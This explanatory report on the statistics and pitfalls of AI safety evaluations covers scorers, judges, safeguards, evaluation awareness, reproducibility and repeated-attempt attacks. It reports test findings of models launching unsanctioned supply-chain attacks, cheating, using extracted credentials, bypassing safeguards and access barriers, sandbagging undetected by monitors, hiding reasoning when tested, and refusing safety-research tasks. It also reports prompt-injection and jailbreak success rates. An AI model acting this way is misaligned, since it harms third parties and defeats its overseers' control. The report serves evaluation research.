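A model's answer to a harmful request may be a page long, so testers need a rule for deciding whether the model refused. A cheap method is to have a program search for typical refusal phrases. A more expensive one is to have another language model judge the answer.

An earlier version of Gringras's paper used a keyword scorer, although his pre-registered plan called for a language-model judge. When he switched to the judge, only one of five exploratory findings stayed much the same. The keyword scorer would have created, reversed or overstated the other four. It showed DeepSeek softening by 14.2 points on borderline requests, whereas the judge showed a change of 3.6 points in the opposite direction. In a sample of the smaller questions that scaffolds passed between calls, the keyword scorer found harmful information in 39.3%, and the judge found it in 4.4%.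 Keyword scoring does badly on scaffolds because it can wrongly count long-winded reasoning about a request as partial compliance.

Judges also disagree with each other. A second model confirmed about 95% of the first judge's verdicts on refusals. But when Gringras had GPT-5.2 re-mark a small sample weighted towards long answers, its agreement with the original verdicts on refusals was only moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

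Even multiple-choice answers can be scored incorrectly. In a side experiment with commercial agent software, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two products. The scoring program had counted the word "I" in sentences such as "I can determine that..." as a choice of option I. After he fixed the error, the gap shrank to 15 points. He found it by reading the answers; his planned statistical checks did not detect it.

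Testers then have to decide how to score answers that the program cannot read. ReAct lowered Gemini's multiple-choice safety score by 1.6 points when Gringras counted these answers as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when he left them out. Both choices are defensible, because a customer who receives an unreadable answer has a faulty product, but the answer is poor evidence of the model's values.

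A reasonable adjustment can reverse a ranking. OpenAI adjusts scores for length on HealthBench, a test of medical advice and its safety, because long answers have more chances to mention something that earns points. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and the newer Astra scored 56.9. GPT-5.5 wrote longer answers, and after the adjustment it scored 56.5 and Astra scored 58.3. OpenAI publishes both sets of scores and the size of the penalty, so readers can judge whether Astra gives better advice or is only more concise.

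Cheating is harder to score. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI found every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes in its cybersecurity evaluations. AISI defines cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal, and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 12.6% of tests. A model that breaks into the scoring system to get the answer has failed the assigned task, but it has also shown hacking ability and a willingness to break rules. A single pass-or-fail score will leave out at least one of these facts.

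### Whether one number can summarise a model's safety

Gringras also examined whether it makes sense to average a model's results into a single safety score. He borrowed a measure from psychological and educational testing, where examiners want to know whether people would keep their places in the ranking if they sat a different set of questions. The generalizability coefficient, G, compares two sources of variation in the models' average scores:

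G = lasting differences between models ÷ (lasting differences between models + differences due to the particular tests)

Both quantities are variances. G would be 1 if the models kept their relative positions under any similar benchmarks and scaffolds, and 0 if the average gave no lasting information about which model is safer.

Gringras estimates that about a quarter (0.251) of the variation in average scores reflects lasting differences between models. His variances imply a standard deviation of about 2.6 points for those differences and about 4.5 points for the variation added by the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds. A model that is three points ahead could easily fall behind on different benchmarks and scaffolds.

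The 95% confidence interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879, which is nearly the whole scale. Gringras obtained it by repeatedly drawing new samples from his list of models and recalculating G each time. Only five models had complete data, so G depended heavily on which of them each sample contained. His estimate of G also rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and falls to 0 if he restores the records he excluded as faulty. The data are therefore insufficient to determine whether an average of these benchmarks is nearly useless or very good.

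Gringras concludes that nobody should use such an average to decide whether to release a model. That seems right, though a low G would not mean that the individual tests were bad. Even excellent tests will produce a low G if the models are about equally safe, because there are few lasting differences to find. Gringras projects that twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G only to about 0.51, so reporting each result separately looks more useful than averaging over more benchmarks and scaffolds.

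### Safeguards on or off

Testing a model without its safeguards shows what it could do, or tends to do, if they failed, while testing it with them shows what a customer can get from the product. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), a position paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, argued that either result alone can mislead. It found that leading companies rarely evaluated both versions, did not use standardised methods and often reported results too vaguely to inform policy. It recommended that companies be required to disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies.

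Two models might each help with 5% of requests for malicious code when their safeguards are on, but with the safeguards off, one might help with 10% and the other with 90%. Customers would see little difference between them. But if somebody stole both models, or found a reliable way around the safeguards, the second would be far more dangerous. Publishing only the 5% figure would hide this danger, while publishing only the 90% figure would make the product look much worse than it is.

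By September 2026, at least one company was publishing some results both with and without a safeguard. OpenAI tested whether its models caused harm in simulated workplaces, for example by making unauthorised purchases or disclosing private data. It ran the tests with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default, which instructs the model when to stop and ask the user for approval.

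| Model | Harmful outcomes without the policy | Harmful outcomes with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Without the policy, Astra caused harm about one-fifth as often as Sol. With it, the figure was closer to two-fifths. The results without the policy are better evidence of how much the model itself improved, while those with the policy are closer to what users will notice.

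"Without safeguards" can mean several things. OpenAI runs many of its tests without the filters and monitoring used in its products, but with the model's refusal training intact. A tester who wants to know what someone could do with a stolen model might need to remove that training as well. Readers therefore need to know which protections were off. OpenAI's experiment after the Hugging Face intrusion suggested that even ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions can greatly change a model's behaviour.

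### The September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the eventual victims rely on. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous hacking, switched off. Astra completed an attack on a target outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

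The 29.2% comes from a test with the classifiers off, so it does not estimate how often the public product attacks anyone. Customers get Astra with the classifiers on, and OpenAI also monitors it for misaligned behaviour whenever it uses tools. Few customers give it a task like AISI's. The test also doesn't show that the public product is safe, because it didn't measure how many of these attacks the classifiers would have stopped. It shows that Astra sometimes goes far beyond its instructions without the classifiers, which matters when a company uses it internally or when someone gets past them.

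The comparison with Sol is harder to interpret, because OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the company took some of the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and planted a tempting shortcut in the surrounding test system. Without production safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

Both results could be correct. OpenAI's test covered only two planted services, and the company warns that a zero rate in that test does not show that Astra would respect every boundary. The models' abilities may also contribute to the difference. AISI counts completed attacks, so a weaker model that tries as often but fails more would look better behaved. Publishing the number of attempted attacks as well as completed ones would help separate willingness from skill.

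A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, points to an earlier AISI evaluation in which Astra performed malicious actions in up to 12% of runs when the instructions left it unclear whether internet access was part of the assignment. Astra's rate has ranged from 0% to 29.2%, depending on the scenario and on what the testers counted.

### How realistic the situation is

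Most tests for misbehaviour use situations chosen to provoke it. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model doing office work runs into a barrier, such as an access-denied message, and testers record whether it looks for a way around. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that the stakes were mostly low and that its other controls would plausibly stop many of these workarounds.

Tests like this are useful for finding rare failures and comparing models. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 ordinary tasks, a tester who runs 500 of them will probably see no misbehaviour. But the resulting rate depends on how hard the testers tried to provoke the model. OpenAI built another scenario around a message board full of improper instructions and repeatedly revised the scenario to elicit bad behaviour. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. If the testers had stopped revising earlier,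 the figure would probably have been lower.

OpenAI tested Astra on simulations of OpenAI employees' coding work to get closer to ordinary use. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, or about six and thirteen per 10,000 tasks. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a service's credentials and used them to read Slack messages. In another, it altered a script to bypass a safeguard.

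These rates are far lower than those from the staged tests and are probably a better guide to what happens inside OpenAI, though the company cautions that its employees' work differs from its customers'. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by having a judge examine the model's written reasoning, and it also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the improvement could therefore be a change in what Astra writes down rather than in what it does.

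The critic on LessWrong points out that the less serious flags were almost exactly as common for Astra as for Sol, and takes this as a sign that OpenAI trained away particular bad behaviours without fixing the underlying problem. That is possible, but a model that had learned better judgement about serious matters while remaining overeager in small ones would produce the same pattern.

### When the model recognises the test

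Testers choose all the conditions described so far, but they only partly control whether the model believes the situation is real. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or hide an ability, and the testers may not notice.

The easiest way to measure evaluation awareness is to search the model's written reasoning for signs that it thinks it is being tested. OpenAI uses a broader category, "verbalized metagaming", which covers any written reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Within that category, it looks for "oversight gaming", where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result's intended meaning. The distinction is useful because a model might remark that a task looks artificial and then do what it would have done anyway.

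Counting how often models write that they are being tested misses any model that recognises a test without mentioning it. Another approach is to show a model records of both tests and real use and ask it to tell them apart. This measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it thinks about the question while working.

A model's awareness of being tested can also change during training. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model voiced this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. The model in that run was not a released product, and part of the rise could be because it had become more willing to mention its suspicions. Still, giving two checkpoints the same test does not guarantee the same conditions, because the later checkpoint may recognize the test more often.

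A model's ability to recognise tests could bias its results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it takes to be real and in 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 2% of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate falls to 8.4%, and at 80% it falls to 3.6%. A developer comparing these scores would see steady progress even though the model's conduct in real situations had not changed.

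Discarding runs in which the model mentions a test would not necessarily solve this. The highest-stakes scenes are often the least believable, so the tester might throw out the most important cases and keep the mild ones. Comparing misbehaviour in runs with and without such remarks has a similar problem, since the two groups may contain different kinds of scenes.

System cards in 2026 treat evaluation awareness as a limit on what the results can prove. OpenAI revised its Astra card on 9 September, six days after publishing it, to emphasise that it measured only metagaming that the model put into words. It removed a chart comparing models on this measure, which it said had caused confusion. It also added that the absence of observed failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.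 Evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 was serious enough that Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment, as the previous section described.

Capability tests are vulnerable too. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on evaluations without being caught, it evaded detection by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI has not reported that Astra does this unprompted, but the result weakens the usual argument for trusting low capability scores, which is that a model's reasoning would reveal deliberate underperformance.

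More realistic tests can reduce the problem. According to a summary by the website Nexairi Mentis, AISI placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory as coding assistants and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. The models could not reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use, and AISI confirmed no cases of sabotage. This result is stronger evidence than it would be if the models had recognized the test. However, two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, frequently refused safety-relevant research tasks, which left them little opportunity to sabotage those tasks.

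Live internet access made AISI's July tests more like a real attack but also allowed the models to act against real third parties. Simulations avoid that danger but give the model more clues that nothing is at stake. A scenario that passes as real with one model may not with its successor, so testers need to measure awareness of being tested again each time they reuse it.

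## Whether a test gives the same result twice

A test can give a different result the second time even if nobody deliberately changes the model or the conditions. How much this matters depends on what people are trying to repeat. Take the break-in test with its 40 tasks. Repeatability means that the same team gets the same result when it runs the test again on the same model. Reproducibility means that another team gets that result using the first team's materials. Replication means that a new test of the same property, with different tasks and perhaps different software, supports the same conclusion. (Some fields swap the words "reproducibility" and "replication".)

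If a team cannot repeat its own result, the cause is either chance or a change the team did not notice. If the team can repeat the result but outsiders cannot, the team has probably left something out of its description of the test. A failed replication that uses a new test is harder to interpret, because the new test may measure something slightly different. AISI's and OpenAI's conflicting results on GPT-6 Astra, described in the previous section, are an example.

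### Chance in the model's answers

A language model writes each token by calculating the probability of every possible next token and drawing one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws the less likely ones. A model can therefore refuse a harmful request in one run and answer the same request in the next.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Each model received every request 20 times, with five random seeds (numbers that start the random draws) at each of four temperatures. An AI judge labelled each response a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. When Larsen held the temperature at 1.0 and changed only the seed, between 12.6% and 23.6% did.

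These percentages depend on how many times the tester sends each request. If a model answers a request one time in ten and otherwise refuses, two runs will disagree 18% of the time, but a set of twenty will contain at least one disagreement 88% of the time. How often a single run matches the majority is a better guide for an evaluator who sends each request once. For Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1.0, one run matched the majority of five on 90.3% of requests.

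Many of the flips were between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Responses to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least consistent, while responses to requests about self-harm hardly varied, so responses may be more consistent where a model's training set a clear rule. All four models have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and Larsen leaves open whether larger models' responses vary as much.

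### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical answers. Larsen still saw labels change for 5% to 12% of requests across five runs. Thinking Machines Lab tested this more directly in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). It gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

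Rounding can make a model give different answers to the same prompt. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding the 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. A busy server may therefore calculate slightly different probabilities from a quiet one. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then follows from the new token.

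When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of this fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, an open program for running models. An evaluator who tests a model on its developer's servers usually cannot turn on such a mode.

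Rounding can change whole scores as well as single words. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a small set of competition maths problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points, probably because more of the changes cancelled out. With 32-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit, the two figures fell to zero and 0.12. Models that write long reasoning were especially sensitive, because an early difference can grow over thousands of tokens.

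Some testers use temperature zero to get steadier results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against this unless the tester wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature. Suppose that in ordinary use, a model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 70% of the time and then refuses, and begins with "Sure" 30% of the time and then complies. At temperature zero it will say "Sorry" almost every time, so the measured compliance rate will be close to 0% even though the model complies in 30% of ordinary conversations.

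### Variation in the judge

An AI judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. Larsen measured this using requests for which a model's responses were identical, character for character, in all five runs at temperature zero. One model had 154 such requests, and the judge gave mixed labels to nine of them (5.8%). For another model, it did so for one request in 643. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature, which probably added to the noise.

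Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge two models' answers to 500 prompts, with the judge's temperature set to zero and its version fixed. She ran the whole comparison three times on one day. The overall scores were 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 out of 100, a spread of only 1.2 points, but an average of 21.2% of the prompts changed between a win, a loss and a tie from one run to another. Between the first and second runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes mostly cancelled in the total. The changes were concentrated among close calls, with 43.4% of exact ties changing on a rerun, compared with about 5% of the clearest verdicts.

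Other judges are much steadier. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero and found that their verdicts flipped at rates from 0.13% to 9.7%. He may have had fewer close calls than Yorke because he compared ten models with an old version of GPT-4, while she compared two nearly equal models. His main judge's ranking had the same leading models in every rerun. For two noisier judges, the top three or top five differed in roughly half of the comparisons between reruns.

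These studies measured the quality of answers, not their safety, but the same problem arises when individual safety verdicts matter. OpenAI's judge flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour in 34 of 54,218 simulated coding tasks (see the previous section). A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless task in 2,000 would produce about 27 false flags, so people need to check each one. An error rate that small would hardly affect an average over thousands of ordinary verdicts.

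### Tools and models that change

Tests of agents also depend on things outside the model. Between two runs, a website may change its layout or block automated visitors, or a new version of a software library may break the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from testing a model to testing a system or several agents adds "a lot more sources of variance". Evaluators can freeze copies of the websites and software that a task needs, but they lose some of the realism of live access.

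Companies also change or withdraw the models themselves. Ayyagari planned to compare a Gemini judge with an older version, but the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study and he had to drop the comparison. He also substituted the nearest successors for some of the models he wanted to rank. Even if a test is fully documented, outsiders can't rerun it on a model they can no longer use.

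A change that nobody announces is harder to detect. In an earlier part of her study, Yorke ran the GPT-4.1 judge in May and August 2026 under a name that did not fix the version. About 19% of outcomes changed, which is no more than she later saw between runs on a single day. Her data therefore give no sign that the judge had changed, but without the same-day comparison, a reader might well have attributed the 19% to an unannounced update.

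### The standard error of a pass rate

If a model passes a share *p* of *n* independent questions, the standard error of its pass rate is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The standard error is roughly how far a measured rate typically falls from the true rate. If a model answers 10% of 500 harmful requests, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. Extending 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval of 7.4% to 12.6%.

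The formula assumes that each question tells the team something new. Suppose the 500 requests are really 50 harmful ideas, each phrased in ten ways. If the model treats all ten phrasings alike, the team has only 50 independent observations and the standard error is 4.2 points. If the phrasing matters somewhat, the answer lies between 1.3 and 4.2. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which let the data decide:

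SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1 ÷ *n*²) × Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)

In this formula, *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the scores on two different questions from the same group, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum covers every such pair in both orders. If a model tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the error grows. Miller compared the two methods on results from Anthropic models. For DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered error was about three times the ordinary one (1.34 against 0.44). For RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only 10% larger.

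Repeated runs of one question are an extreme case of related questions. They show how consistently the model handles that question, but reveal nothing about questions that the test left out. If each of *n* questions gets *K* attempts, the squared standard error is

SE² = (variation between questions + variation within a question ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*

More attempts shrink only the second term. Suppose the 40 tasks of the break-in test range evenly from impossible to trivial for the model, so that its average success rate is 50%. Miller calculates the variance in this case as 1/12 between tasks and 1/6 between attempts at the same task. One attempt per task would give a standard error of 7.9 points, and ten attempts would reduce it to 5.0. A team that treated its 400 attempts as 400 independent questions would report 2.5. Even with unlimited attempts, the error would not fall below 4.6 points, because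 there would still be only 40 tasks.

Whether the first term belongs in the sum depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of questions like them. If the team wants to know only how the model does on these 40 tasks, it can leave out the variation between tasks, and the standard error is 2.0 points. Safety claims are usually about the wider set, since attackers will not limit themselves to these 40 tasks.

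### Ten runs against a simulated network

AISI built a simulated attack on a corporate network, called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the model, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

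It is tempting to conclude that the model had become twice as good at this attack. The ordinary formula already gives very wide intervals, and it is unreliable for so few runs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that it usually makes intervals too narrow on small samples. If a model succeeds every time or never, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean complete certainty after ten runs. They recommend either a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate *p* that satisfies

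(observed rate − *p*)² ≤ 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*

| Checkpoint of Mythos Preview | Completed attacks | Ordinary 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% |
| Newer | 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% |

The Wilson intervals overlap between 31% and 60%, so any single success rate in that range is compatible with both results. Overlap is a crude check, and comparing the results directly is better. Nine of the 20 attempts across both checkpoints succeeded. If chance alone had decided which nine, the two groups of ten would have differed by three or more successes about 37% of the time. A 95% interval for the difference, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from 12 percentage points in favour of the earlier checkpoint to 60 points in favour of the newer one.

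The newer checkpoint may still be more capable. The simple Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues describe, which treats every success rate as equally plausible beforehand, gives about a 90% chance that it is better at this attack. That is enough to justify a bet, but not a claim about how fast the model is improving. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Those runs would be expensive, because AISI allowed each one up to 100 million tokens.

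AISI has other evidence that the newer checkpoint is stronger. The newer checkpoint finished a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never finished it. AISI also records how many of the 32 steps each run completes (an average of 22 for the earlier checkpoint), which gives more information than whether the run finished.

For some decisions the difference hardly matters. Three successes in ten runs show that the earlier checkpoint could take over this network without help, and its true success rate is unlikely to be below about 11%. However, all ten runs attacked the same network, so they cannot show how often the model would succeed against a different one. AISI also notes that its simulations lack the active defenders and security tools that real networks often have.

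### What an outsider needs to repeat a test

An outsider first needs to know exactly which version the evaluator tested. Both checkpoints in AISI's reports are called Claude Mythos Preview, so a researcher who knows only the product name cannot tell which result to compare with a new one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) requested the latest version of a judge in its main runs and did not log which version answered. A month later, nobody could have identified that version from the name alone. A separate study on the same day did log the version, and all 2,250 requests went to 1.13.0, so the main runs probably used it too.

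The outsider also needs the settings, including temperature, token limits, tools, the number of attempts and, for models that evaluators run themselves, the numerical precision and hardware. They need the exact prompts for the model and the judge, the judge's version, and the rule for converting the judge's responses into scores. Evaluators can share some of this as software. AISI, which already offers a public testing toolkit called Inspect, announced in June 2026 that it was open-sourcing parts of the research stack behind its evaluations.

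Full logs of what the model and the judge wrote are useful even when an exact repeat is impossible. If a company has withdrawn the model, an outsider can still rescore the saved answers, look for cheating and calculate clustered standard errors. Yorke published the raw output of every judge run. She also tried to reproduce the score that the makers of the benchmark she used had published for one model, and got 48.0% compared with their 48.6%. She points out that this shows only that the totals are close, and her own reruns show how many individual verdicts can differ when the totals are similar.

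### Why a repeatable test can still be wrong

Yorke also tried a judge that returned only a verdict, with no reasoning first and several other instructions removed. On a rerun, 5.6% of its outcomes changed, compared with 21.2% for the original judge. But its verdicts differed from the original judge's on 41.6% of prompts, mostly because it called many more ties, and it lowered the overall score by about four points. The data don't show which judge was right. A team that chose the verdict-only judge for its consistency might be choosing one that misses small differences every time.

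A test can give the same wrong result every time. In Gringras's study, a scoring program counted the word "I" as a choice of option I, and a second team running the same program on the same answers would have reproduced the error exactly. A different scorer would be more likely to expose such an error, which is a reason to value rough agreement between two different tests above an exact match between two copies of the same test.

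### The case for keeping questions private

Publishing every question would make a test easy to reproduce but could soon spoil it. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published question and its answer may end up in the training data. A later model can then score well from memory. On a test of harmful behaviour, a model might learn to refuse the published requests while still answering similar ones. Some questions are also too dangerous to publish.

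According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST announced an evaluation programme in July 2026 that keeps its test data away from model developers for the first of these reasons. Researchers can contribute their own datasets, and NIST will run leading models on them, so more than one group can test a model on questions its developer has not seen.

When test questions are secret, outsiders cannot spot an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key. Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing a few sample questions, the scoring rules and the result for each question, listed by number without the text. Others could then calculate the error bars and notice odd patterns, such as a supposedly easy question that every model fails. A second evaluator could check the full set under a confidentiality agreement.

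Private questions also don't stay private indefinitely. When an evaluator tests a model on its developer's servers, the developer receives the questions, and the evaluator has to trust it not to train on them. Evaluators therefore need to write new questions from time to time. They can compare scores on the old and new sets only if they run some of the same models on both, which is difficult when companies withdraw old models.

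## How many attempts a test allows

A model's answers vary from run to run, so a harmful request that it refuses once may succeed when sent again. A test that sends each request once measures how often the model complies on a single attempt. An attacker with time to retry cares more about the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which can be far higher.

### From one attempt to many

If every attempt has the same probability *p* of making the model fail, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *k* attempts is

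1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the model withstands *k* independent attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At *p* = 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts. A company that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests can keep *k* small.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic tested whether Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, could exploit known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), the model gained the ability to run code of its choice in four of 410 runs, or just under 1%. If every run had that chance, an attacker would have a 62% chance of succeeding at least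 once in 100 runs. But if all four successes involved the same easy flaw, extra runs would mostly exploit that flaw again.

### When some requests are weaker than others

Suppose half of the requests in a test make the model fail 2% of the time, and the other half never do. The average failure rate is 1%. Over 100 attempts, each request in the first half has an 87% chance of producing at least one failure, so the model fails at least once on about 43% of all requests. Treating every request as having the average 1% rate would have given 63%.

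If one request in 100 always gets a harmful response and the rest never do, the average failure rate is 1%, and it stays at 1% however often an attacker repeats the requests. In one of Anthropic's tests, Haiku 5.5 gave harmless responses to 99.71% of harmful requests, so it failed on 0.29%. The share of requests that would get a harmful response at least once in 100 attempts could be anywhere from 0.29%, if the same requests always succeed, to 25%, if every request is equally likely to succeed on each attempt.

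Tests of prompt injection show this effect in real models. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an AI reads, such as an email or a webpage. The table's results for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The results for the two later models come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the one-attempt rate.

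| Model | Success in one attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Success if all attempts were equally likely to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The formula is close for Opus 4.5 at ten attempts but badly wrong at 100. More than a third of the cases withstood all 100 attempts, which would be very unlikely if all the cases were equally vulnerable.

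A low average success rate can also hide how many requests have some chance of working. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five open models. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Part of the increase may come from temperature, which was zero for the single answers and 1.0 for the repeated ones.

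Repeating a request so often also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find a "harmful" answer to 63% of requests even if the model never gave one. Olmo's result suggests that the judge was much more accurate than this, at least on Olmo's answers, because an error rate of about one in 50,000 would alone produce the whole 17.9%.

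The number of attempts can change which model looks safer. Angell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B, but to more of them after 1,000 samples each.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

Running thousands of attempts on every request is expensive, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried to predict the results from a smaller number. They assume that the requests' individual failure rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. A small α means that many requests have failure rates close to zero. For a large number of attempts *N*, the share of requests that fail at least once is then approximately

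1 − *C* ÷ *N*ᵅ, where *C* = Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The parameter α determines how quickly the danger grows with the number of attempts. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, α is 0.99, so making ten times as many attempts reduces the share of requests on which the attack has not yet succeeded by about 90%. For another attack on the same model, α is 0.16, and the reduction is about 31%.

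The team's preferred method takes the share of requests that failed during the small test and uses α to predict the share that will fail after more attempts. If 75% have failed after 100 attempts and α is 0.37, the method predicts that the remaining 25% will shrink to about 11% after 1,000 attempts, by which point 89% will have failed.

Feng and colleagues checked their predictions on 159 harmful requests, using every combination of three automated attacks, two models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request, then predicted the result at 1,000 attempts from samples of 100. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which applies the repeated-attempt formula to each request's observed rate, was off by 12.04 points. It does worse because it assumes that a request that failed in all 100 sampled attempts will always fail.

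The errors mostly ran in the unsafe direction. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, the worst by 6 points.

The team also tested whether the Beta distribution fitted the data. It passed in nine of the 12 combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. Predictions for the two combinations where it failed were still within 2.3 points of the true values, so the method can tolerate some mismatch, though two cases are too few to show how much.

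A Beta distribution also implies that every request will eventually work. Feng and colleagues offer a version in which some requests never work, so the success rate levels off below 100%. A small test can't easily show which version is right, because a request that works once in 10,000 attempts will fail all 100 attempts in a test 99% of the time. The choice of version has little effect on a prediction for 1,000 attempts but a large effect on one for a million.

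The fitted values also apply to only one set of requests and one attack, so a new attack requires a new test. To limit costs, Feng and colleagues did not test the most expensive frontier models.

Their method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. From 200 attempts per request, they predicted that attackers would need 466, 382 and 197 attempts to succeed on 95% of requests in three of the combinations. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. This kind of estimate is easier to compare with an attacker's budget than a success rate at an arbitrary number of attempts is.

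### What a clean result proves
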